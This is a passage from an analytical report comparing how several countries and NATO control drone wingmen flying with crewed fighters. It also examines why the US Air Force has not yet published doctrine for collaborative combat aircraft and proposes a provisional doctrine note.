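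Britain's joint publications are more general. *Human-Machine Teaming*, a 2018 Joint Concept Note, considers how people and machines should divide work across all the armed forces. Concept notes explore ideas about the future and contain no orders. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a doctrine publication from 2017, commits Britain to keeping weapons under human control, but the Ministry of Defence wrote it with remotely piloted aircraft such as the Reaper in mind.

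The RAF has also flown less than its strategy might suggest. It cancelled Mosquito, its jet-powered demonstrator, in 2022. Its first autonomous collaborative platform (ACP) in service is StormShroud, a small propeller-driven drone that jams radars to protect Typhoon and F-35B fighters. The RAF's *StormShroud Takes Flight* describes the first in-service flight, which 216 Squadron made over a range in northern England in June 2025.

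Ground operators handle StormShroud, so a fighter pilot benefits from its jamming without having to direct it. In the invented mission, the same arrangement would cut the pilot's formation from eight aircraft to six. But a small propeller drone can't keep up with an F-22, so it would have to be in place before the fight began.

The RAF aimed to operate disposable ACPs by the end of 2024. StormShroud arrived in May 2025, and *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Tranche 2* (2025), a notice to industry from the defence ministry's purchasing agency, DE&S, calls it the first ACP formally delivered to the service. DE&S was then only starting to consult companies about the next batch, which leaves little time to meet the 2030 goal.

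### Australia

Australia has done the most thorough publicly known testing of control from a larger aircraft. In the June 2025 trial, one E-7A operator directed two real MQ-28s and a digital one. The Australian Department of Defence's *Key milestone in development of Australian made combat drone* (2025) confirms that there was a single operator. According to Boeing, the MQ-28s were simulating their planned role of flying ahead of crewed aircraft and protecting them, which is also what the CCAs do in the invented mission.

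That operator had no aircraft of their own to fly. An E-7A has ten mission consoles. At three aircraft per operator, eight CCAs would occupy three consoles, leaving seven for the radar plane's normal work of tracking the enemy and directing fighters.

The missile firing in December 2025 needed even more people per drone. An E-7A and a Super Hornet both supported a single MQ-28, according to The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025). That is a sensible way to run a first live missile test, but it doesn't show how many drones a crew could handle in a fight.

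The aircraft's range of tasks has since grown to include its first attack on a ground target (Scanlon, 2026, *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat drops its first bomb in strike test*). The American command in the Pacific brought the MQ-28 into the Valiant Shield exercise partly to refine tactics, techniques and procedures (D'Urso, 2026, *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Take Part in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026*). A Boeing executive called its appearance there a "first step" (Novelly, 2026, *An Australian CCA flew in a Pacific exercise*). Both descriptions suggest that the tactics were far from finished in mid-2026.

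Australia has published no doctrine for the MQ-28 and no planned ratio of aircraft to pilots. It also has less need for a high ratio. Arthur (2026), in *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones*, reports that the air force expects to have ten operational aircraft by 2028. A single formation of eight would use most of them.

The Australian government and Boeing agree on what happened, so the evidence on that point is reliable. The Australian Department of Defence's *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025) confirms that the missile hit its target and announces about A$1.4 billion to turn the MQ-28 into an operational aircraft. But the government was justifying that spending and Boeing was selling the aircraft, and neither has published how often an order to the aircraft failed or how busy the operators were.

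### China

China has given the clearest public account of who in a fighter would direct the drones. In the two-seat J-20S, the front pilot flies and fights while the rear-seat operator manages formations of uncrewed aircraft, coordinates information, and plans attacks on land and sea targets (Li, 2026, *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A, J-20S*). The account comes from a commentator on state television, though, and doesn't give the number of drones one person can manage.

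The list of duties is a reason to doubt how many CCAs the second crew member could direct. The number was 14 in the earlier workload example, but it would fall to seven if these other duties took half of the attention meant for the CCAs. Janes cites an earlier Chinese newspaper report in which the second crew member also manages radar detection and missile attack, which would reduce the number further.

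Moriki Aita studies the Chinese armed forces at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. In *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power* (2025), he expects AI to help the rear-seat operator of the J-20S control several drones at once. The drones would fly ahead into dangerous airspace while the J-20S stayed far behind. Aita thinks the United States is cautiously refining quality while China puts speed and numbers first.

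Aita relied mainly on a September 2025 parade in Beijing and Chinese officials' statements about it. The officials had promised that all the equipment on show was in active service, so he judged it highly likely that a new stealth drone was already entering mass production. Fifteen months later, Chinese state media had still not given the designation of one stealth drone from the parade, and suggested only that it could "potentially" serve as a wingman (Liang (2026), in *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention*). China may be keeping the details secret, but an aircraft's appearance in a parade is weak evidence that squadrons are using it.

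There is stronger evidence that the GJ-11, a tailless stealth drone, is in service. An official film in November 2025 showed one flying with a J-20 and a J-16D, a jamming jet. In the film, a fighter pilot says he is "already collaborating with Xuanlong", the drone's code name, according to the South China Morning Post. This was China's first public footage of a crewed fighter working with a drone, but the film was promotional, and the pilot's line doesn't establish who was controlling the GJ-11.

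Later footage suggests that people on the ground control the GJ-11. Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026) describes operators who control the whole flight from a cabin that a transport aircraft can carry to the front. They learned the job in five months, and their training sessions usually last more than six hours. At least two of them worked on the drone's first live strike. So China has shown several people directing one drone, which is closer to a Reaper crew than to one pilot with eight CCAs. A J-20S may also be able to control the GJ-11, but state media haven't shown this.

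Chinese military writing on the subject is mostly about the future. Strategists use the term "intelligentized warfare" for war in which AI and networks link many kinds of weapon. Aita reports that they expect it to become normal for crewed aircraft to fly with several drones. A pilot could not use this theory to decide which drone to attend to first. The rules that Chinese units follow are secret, so a doctrine for the J-20S could exist without outsiders knowing. In November 2020, for example, the country's top military body issued a trial outline for joint operations without releasing the text.

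### Russia

The public evidence from Russia is little more than one formation flight and one wrecked drone. In September 2019 the defence ministry released video of an S-70 flying with a Su-57 for about half an hour, and said that the drone extended the fighter's radar coverage. CSIS later called the pairing "compelling evidence" of a Russian effort to build CCAs. It is good evidence that Russia wants them, but the video doesn't show whether a Su-57 pilot could direct the drone, because someone on the ground could have been controlling it. The S-70 that a fighter shot down over Ukraine in 2024 doesn't settle that question either.

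In 2023, the Su-57's manufacturer patented a two-seat version intended partly to coordinate groups of aircraft, including drones. Russia has published no doctrine for this role and has not said how many aircraft one crew would direct.

### France, Germany and Turkey

France flew a stealth drone beside a fighter earlier than the other countries described here. In March 2014 the nEUROn, an experimental aircraft that Dassault built with European partners, flew in formation with a Rafale. Ground operators controlled the drone, and the test was mainly about keeping the aircraft safely apart. France now plans a combat drone to accompany an upgraded Rafale in the 2030s.

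Germany has the highest ratio of drones to controllers in a European flight. In 2018 Airbus reported that a "mission group commander" aboard a crewed command aircraft had controlled five target drones over the Baltic. US Navy pilots directed three from a Super Hornet, but the Airbus commander did not have to fly a fighter, and Airbus gave no measurements of workload. Since 2025 the company has been offering the German air force an adapted version of the Valkyrie, the drone flown at Eglin. The Munich simulator research is probably still the German military's best contribution to a future doctrine.

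In December 2022 the two countries and Spain agreed to put €3.2 billion into the Future Combat Air System, according to CSIS. It would pair a new fighter with uncrewed aircraft called remote carriers. Dassault and Airbus have argued for years about who should lead work on the fighter. Nobody can decide in detail how the fighter's pilot would give orders until its design is settled.

Turkey has gone furthest with a jet-powered drone that can fight other aircraft without a crewed fighter in control. In November 2025 its manufacturer, Baykar, announced that a Kızılelma had found a jet-powered target with its own radar and shot it down with a Turkish missile. Nine days later Boeing claimed a first for the MQ-28, but only with the AIM-120 missile. F-16s flew with the Kızılelma, but operators at a ground station controlled it. Turkish officials talk of teaming such drones with KAAN, the country's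 future fighter, but they have not published a doctrine or a ratio of drones to fighters.

### NATO's levels of control

NATO's closest text to such a doctrine is STANAG 4586, its technical standard for drone control stations. The table shows how the standard's five levels of access apply to the invented mission.

| Level | What the controller can do | Possible use with the CCAs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's data through someone else | Headquarters sees a sensor aircraft's picture through the radar plane |
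| 2 | Receive the data directly | The F-22 gets tracks straight from an ally's sensor aircraft |
| 3 | Operate the sensors or other equipment | A specialist aboard the radar plane runs the jammers |
| 4 | Direct the flight, except take-off and landing | The F-22 pilot has custody |
| 5 | Direct everything, including take-off and landing | The home squadron launches and recovers the aircraft |

NATO designed the standard so that one country's control station could operate another country's drone, at a time when most of its members' drones were for reconnaissance. Software supplied with each type of drone translates common messages into that drone's own commands. The messages include requests to take control and replies granting or refusing it, so the standard already covers part of the handover proposed earlier.

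The levels could also prevent many arguments between allies. A country that lends a jamming drone could grant Level 3 and keep Level 4, which would let the borrower choose what to jam but not where the drone flies. But the levels describe access to one drone at a time. They don't cover how many drones a person may direct, whose order has priority when two allies disagree, or what a group of aircraft should do when a pilot calls a play.

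NATO's general air doctrine, AJP-3.3, covers how an allied commander plans and directs air operations, well above the level of one pilot and a few drones. NATO's guidance for training drone operators is written for people whose main job is operating the drone. Allied CCAs are more likely to connect through the American standards that Washington has already shared with Australia.

### Where to put the controller

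A second seat, as in the J-20S, keeps the controller close enough to the drones for a direct radio link, but it has two drawbacks besides the usual objections to adding a crew member. Only the two-seat fighters can direct drones, so commanders have to protect them or lose that ability. One missile can also kill both the pilot and the controller, so someone or something else must still be able to take over the drones.

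An operator on a radar plane has colleagues to share the work and a more powerful transmitter. In the earlier jamming example, with the controller 400 kilometres away and transmitting at 1 watt, the jammer could break the link from 763 kilometres from the missile carrier. If the controller transmitted at 100 watts, the jammer would have to come within 76 kilometres. That much power would help an enemy find a stealth fighter, but a radar plane is already transmitting.

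The difficulty is that the enemy will target the radar plane. If the enemy shoots it down in the invented mission, the formation loses its early warning and its controller together. If it turns away at 200 metres a second, it gets 12 kilometres farther each minute from CCAs that hold their positions. Australia's tests don't show how an operator would cope with that, because nobody was attacking the E-7A.

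A lower ratio of CCAs to fighters is the simplest choice and the most expensive. At two CCAs per fighter, the eight in the invented mission would need four F-22s instead of one. The extra fighters would also solve the problem of succession, because if the enemy shot down one F-22, the other three pilots could take over its CCAs without any of them directing more than three. Three is the illustrative ceiling for a single-seat pilot with enemy fighters approaching, and one pilot directing all eight would be far above it even before any losses.

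For protecting a radar plane, the public evidence favours splitting control of the CCAs between the radar plane and nearby fighters. An operator aboard the radar plane could direct them during a quiet patrol, as Australia has shown with two CCAs. Two or more fighters would fly nearby, each ready to take over a small group if jamming began or the radar plane had to flee. This would use more crewed aircraft than Lockheed Martin's figure of eight CCAs per pilot implies, but nobody would have to do much more than people have already done in flight.

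The ratios in the table are the highest that each country or its companies have made public for one person directing real aircraft.

| Country | Closest published text | What has flown | Who controlled the drones | Highest ratio | Reliability of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2024 strategy and 2018 concept note | StormShroud jamming drone | Ground operators | Not published | High for the texts, which are official |
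| Australia | No doctrine for the MQ-28 | MQ-28 with a radar plane and fighters, including a missile shot and a bomb | Operator aboard an E-7A | 2, plus 1 digital | High for the events, but no error rates |
| China | None public | GJ-11 with a J-20 and a J-16D, and a live strike | Ground operators; the J-20S rear seat is a stated role | Not published | Low, mostly state media |
| Russia | None public | S-70 with a Su-57 | Unclear | Not published | Low, mostly an official video |
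| France | None public | nEUROn with a Rafale | Ground operators | Not published | Moderate, from the manufacturer |
| Germany | None public | Five target drones with a crewed command aircraft | Commander aboard that aircraft | 5 | Moderate, from the manufacturer |
| Turkey | None public | Kızılelma with F-16s, including a missile shot | Ground operators | Not published | Moderate, from the manufacturer |

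## Why the doctrine has not been written

Doctrine normally records what crews have learned, and hardly any pilots have directed a real CCA in flight. This is the best-supported reason why no major air force has published a doctrine for directing them. Secrecy, changing software, divided authority and old habits also play a part, but none of them would stop an air force from publishing a few basic principles. Supporters of CCAs disagree about whether air forces should publish such principles before they have more experience.

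### Too little experience

The first publicly known flight in which a fighter pilot directed one of the Air Force's new CCAs took place in October 2026. The calculation that put an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate after 300 faultless trials puts it at 95% after one faultless flight. Simulations and flights with stand-in aircraft give engineers much more evidence. But a doctrine writer can't learn from a flight with one drone how a pilot divides attention among several, or how two pilots share them.

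The Air Force did not send its own CCAs to a larger exercise until December 2026. Trevithick and Altman point out that the Federal Aviation Administration restricts where uncrewed aircraft, including military ones, may fly, so the service would have needed clearances just to fly the four aircraft from Nevada to Florida.

Experience may keep building slowly even after the aircraft enter service. Air Force officials have indicated that crews could do their CCA training in simulators, so that the aircraft fly less and cost less to maintain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). Squadrons would then have fewer real flights to learn from.

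A weaker reason for the missing doctrine is that CCAs are not yet in service, so no fighter squadron has to learn it this year. But the Air Force published its note on AI while Airmen were still learning to use the tools, and it has already ordered CCAs in quantity. The people who design the training need the doctrine before the first squadron becomes operational.

None of the major air forces in other countries has published a doctrine either, even though their chains of command and software differ. This suggests a shared cause, which could be inexperience, secrecy about tactics, or both.

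### Secrecy and changing software

The US Air Force could have a finished set of TTPs without telling anyone. It keeps its ratio of aircraft to pilots secret, and in December 2026 it cited operational security when it declined to give details of the flight to Florida, although online flight trackers had already spotted all four aircraft.

Air Force officers' public remarks suggest that the service doesn't have finished tactics that it is keeping secret. In February 2026 Heather Penney asked Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, commander of the Experimental Operations Unit, whether the unit had developed specific concepts of operations and TTPs for CCAs. According to the AFA transcript, he replied that it had some, "a bunch of whiteboard ideas". The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft at Creech* reports that five months later, the main goal of an exercise in Nevada was still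 to build the "foundational" TTPs. An officer might play down secret work at a public event, but it would be odd for the Air Force to keep describing finished tactics as unfinished.

Secrecy better explains missing tactics, techniques and procedures than missing doctrine. An air force can classify how many aircraft each pilot directs and still publish the principle that only one person at a time may give orders to a collaborative combat aircraft.

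Changing software also affects the details of doctrine more than its principles. The contracts for mission autonomy run for six years, and the Air Force will pay the full licence fee only for software that meets crews' needs in combat, GovConWire reports. Brig. Gen. David Epperson told the AFA panel that he expected the software to change "quite a bit between now and fielding". A rule written today for how far apart the carriers should fly in Drawbridge might need rewriting within a year. But through several generations of aircraft, the Air Force has kept the principle that one commander should direct air power across a theatre.

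### Divided authority and fighter habits

Several organisations would have to contribute to a CCA doctrine. Air Force Materiel Command buys the aircraft and runs the early tests, and a separate test centre judges whether new weapons are ready for use. Air Combat Command prepares fighter units for war and, through the Experimental Operations Unit, writes the first TTPs. The LeMay Center writes doctrine. According to the U.S. Air Force, officials had to combine Materiel Command's authority over testing with Air Combat Command's authority over operations to hold the unit's April 2026 exercise so early.

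There was a long argument over who was in charge of earlier drones. In 2007 Deputy Defense Secretary Gordon England stopped the Air Force from taking the lead on higher-flying drones for all the services and set up a task force instead. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, then repeated its advice to make a single body accountable. The Pentagon disagreed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Surprise Here*.

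Divided authority is a plausible cause of delay, but there is little direct evidence for it. The argument shows that responsibility can stay unclear for years, but not that this delayed any doctrine. The April exercise also suggests that the Air Force can bring its commands together when senior leaders want a result.

The evidence on fighter culture is even thinner. Epperson said people had first pictured CCAs in a normal fighter formation, and he warned testers against treating a CCA as "just another fighter aircraft", but he didn't link this habit to any delay. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Mitchell Paper Urges USAF to Involve Operators Early*, Penney reported in 2022 that surveys of combat pilots showed "great skepticism" about whether CCAs could join their formations without causing new problems.

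Old habits better explain what a first draft of the doctrine might get wrong than why no draft exists, because they should also have made one easier to write. An air force that thought of CCAs as ordinary wingmen could have adapted its rules for a flight of four and published them by now.

### The Experimental Operations Unit

The Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada is the organisation closest to producing the missing guidance. It began as a detachment in 2023, and its parent, the 53rd Wing, made it the equivalent of a squadron on 5 June 2025, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit activated, accelerating Collaborative Combat Aircraft integration* (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* gives 2024 as the founding year, but Jensen said in February 2026 that he had arrived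 almost three years earlier, which fits the Air Force's date of 2023.

Jensen, a Reaper pilot, started the unit with an F-35 pilot. That mix should make the unit less likely to copy fighter formations out of habit. He said its task was to discover how to use CCAs most effectively, and called "discover" the key word. The unit tries ideas in simulation and then checks them in flight. Jensen compared the mission autonomy software to a student pilot, who has to show they can stay in their airspace and avoid other aircraft before taking on anything harder.

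In November 2024, the Air Force was adding to its order of CCAs, partly to develop tactics (Losey, 2024, *Air Force buying more drone wingmen to develop operational tactics*).

A new weapon usually goes through research and prototyping, then developmental tests of whether it meets its specification, and then operational tests of whether ordinary crews can use it. Crews then refine their tactics, and doctrine writers draw on the results. Jensen said that getting a new capability to combat crews typically takes 10 to 15 years, and that his unit wanted to do it in two or three. To shorten the process, the unit involves operators from the prototype stage.

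| Step | Usual method | The unit's method |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | Engineers and companies do most of the work | Operators comment almost daily and help set requirements |
| Developmental tests | Test crews check the specification | Operators work beside them and try out concepts |
| Operational tests | Begin after most developmental tests | Independent testers watch the unit's exercises early |
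| TTPs | Mature after crews receive the aircraft | Operators draft them throughout |
| Doctrine | Follows settled tactics | The Air Force has not published a plan for this step |

The last row shows a gap in an otherwise sensible method. Jensen said the unit's charter began with DOTMLPF-P, a standard military checklist whose first letter stands for doctrine. When he listed the unit's initial priorities, he named organisation, training, personnel and facilities from that checklist, but not doctrine. That order was reasonable for a small unit that had to get aircraft flying, but it means the Air Force could reach the end of the decade with tested tactics and no agreed principles behind them.

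Major American weapon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability because of "slow, linear development approaches", according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). That is a good reason to want a faster method, but GAO also found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the Pentagon's fast-track route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, which can delay delivery.

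Working in parallel also creates a risk that the usual sequence avoids, because operators may build a tactic around a prototype's weakness that the next version doesn't have. The Air Force accepts this risk partly because the lessons can improve later aircraft. In February 2026, an acquisition official said that the unit's flights would lead to requirements for the second batch of CCA designs (Defense Daily, *Experimental Operations Unit Flights To Spur CCA Increment 2 Requirements*). The service had already announced plans for another new unit to work out how to fight with one-way attack drones (Air & Space Forces Magazine).

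### How long codification takes

Agile Combat Employment, the scheme for spreading aircraft across small airfields, is the most useful precedent. Units in the Pacific began practising it under that name in about 2017. The Air Force released its first doctrine note on the scheme about four years later, on 14 December 2021, to "codify and develop" the approach (Hadley, 2021, *Air Force Releases First Doctrine Note on Agile Combat Employment*). A revised note followed only eight months after that.

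Guidance for remotely piloted aircraft took longer. Armed Predators began flying in combat in 2001, and the American services produced a joint concept of operations for drones in 2007. The Air Force still has no separate doctrine volume on them, because its general publications work well enough. Even extensive combat experience therefore doesn't lead to new doctrine unless someone decides that the existing texts are inadequate.

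These two cases suggest four to six years between regular use and a first official text.

| Starting point | Four years later | Six years later |
|---|---|---|
| The unit begins as a detachment, 2023 | 2027 | 2029 |
| An F-22 pilot first directs a CCA, October 2026 | October 2030 | October 2032 |

The second starting point is fairer, because the 2023 detachment had no CCAs to fly. On that basis, the first operational squadrons could form before they have any doctrine to learn. But two precedents are weak support for a forecast, and both could mislead. Dispersed basing used familiar aircraft with human crews, so its rules were probably easier to write. On the other hand, the Air Force has had people working full-time on CCA tactics since before the aircraft flew, which it didn't do for the Predator.

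### The case for writing early

Penney complained in 2022 that the Air Force was rushing to develop autonomous aircraft without working out how it would use them. Engineers had concentrated on replacing the pilot's individual tasks, such as navigation and managing sensors, and neglected how the aircraft would work with people. She argued that engineers could not add teamwork later. She also noted that the Air Force had few pilots of its newest fighters to spare for writing tactics.

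Dispersed basing supports her argument. TWZ's *Fury Loyal Wingman Arrives At Creech AFB For Agile Combat Deployment Trials* (2026) reports that the Air Force included Agile Combat Employment in the CCA requirements from the start, so companies could design aircraft that need few people and little equipment on the ground. No published text gives them similar guidance on the pilot's authority. If a company has to decide what a CCA does when two people give it conflicting orders, its answer will become the rule by default. The Air Force plans to choose its main software supplier by summer 2027, and changing such a rule will be harder after that.

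The payment scheme for mission autonomy depends partly on crews' feedback, so it also needs some agreed principles. If one pilot wants to be asked before a CCA changes course and another doesn't, the company can't satisfy both, and its fee may depend on which pilot gives the feedback.

Congress has shown more interest in getting the aircraft built than in how pilots will use them. In July 2025 the House Armed Services Committee expected full-scale production "as soon as possible" after successful flight demonstrations, according to Aviation Today's *HASC Wants USAF to Lay Out Plan for Full-Scale Production of CCA* (2025). The committee's draft text for the 2027 defence bill again supported a rapid move to production, while testing continued to mature the "teaming concepts defining this capability". This closely fits Penney's complaint, because the programme would enter production before its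 defining concepts are mature.

Lawmakers have asked some questions about how CCAs would be used. For the 2026 bill, the House committee directed the Air Force to brief it on the missions planned for CCAs and the controls their pilots would have, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate committee wanted to know how the F-35 would fit in and whether the Experimental Operations Unit was duplicating other testing. A draft defence bill called for a report by 1 March 2027, including "employment concepts" for the F-47, one of the fighters meant to direct CCAs (TWZ's *In Limbo F/A-XX Naval Fighter Gets ‘Full Funding’ Nod From Congress*).

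These requests could force the Air Force to settle parts of a concept of operations, but none of them is for doctrine itself, and the answers may never become public. GAO's 2026 assessment doesn't separately review the CCA programme, so the auditors haven't applied much pressure either.

### The case for waiting

Gen. Mark Kelly, then head of Air Combat Command, made the opposing case in September 2022. He wanted to give pilots the technology and let them use a quick series of exercises to find out what worked. Otherwise, he warned, the Air Force could end up with an "exquisite" failure and have to start again at great cost.

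Recent history gives his view some support. If the Air Force had written its doctrine in January 2025, it might have relied on Maj. Gen. Joseph Kunkel's optimism about larger groups. A year later, Jensen reported a high mental burden. A doctrine written in 2022 might have started from a formation of one crewed fighter and three CCAs, which Epperson now regards as a trap.

Official assumptions are also hard to remove. The Air Force still uses the total of 1,000 CCAs, although it has moved away from the two-per-fighter ratio behind that number. A provisional number in a doctrine could last just as long once squadrons train to it and budgets depend on it.

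Penney and Kelly both wanted pilots involved early. Penney wanted to avoid splitting the leadership of a formation, but she accepted that only experiments and flights with real crews could show how. The Air Force partly gave them both what they wanted when it set up its detachment the year after they spoke. The remaining dispute is whether any doctrine should be written before those flights. Kelly's argument is convincing for numbers, distances and plays, which depend on how the aircraft perform, but much weaker for questions of authority. Test flights cannot show who should answer for a borrowed CCA, because that is a decision for commanders.

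### A provisional doctrine

The Air Force could therefore publish a short doctrine note on CCAs now and leave the numbers to its classified TTPs. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who manages the programme, has defended early exercises by arguing that an "85% solution" today is better than a perfect one that never arrives. The same reasoning applies to doctrine, provided readers can tell which parts are incomplete.

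A note could make this clear by marking whether each rule was flown with CCAs, tried only in simulation, or chosen by commanders as a matter of authority. Rules in the first two groups should lapse after a year unless the Experimental Operations Unit renews them with new evidence. Some crews would still treat a provisional rule as settled, but an expiry date would at least force somebody to review it. The two notes on dispersed basing came eight months apart, which shows that the Air Force can revise this kind of text quickly.

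The best time to publish would be before the software decision in 2027, so that the competing companies could build to the same rules. Other parts of the service could use them too. Air Force leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with AI agents in general, according to Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*

For the invented mission, such a note would establish that each CCA obeys one controller at a time, that the operator aboard the radar plane takes over if the enemy shoots down the F-22, and that the silent missile carrier must hold its fire. It wouldn't cover how far forward the pilot should send the jammers, or whether eight aircraft are too many.
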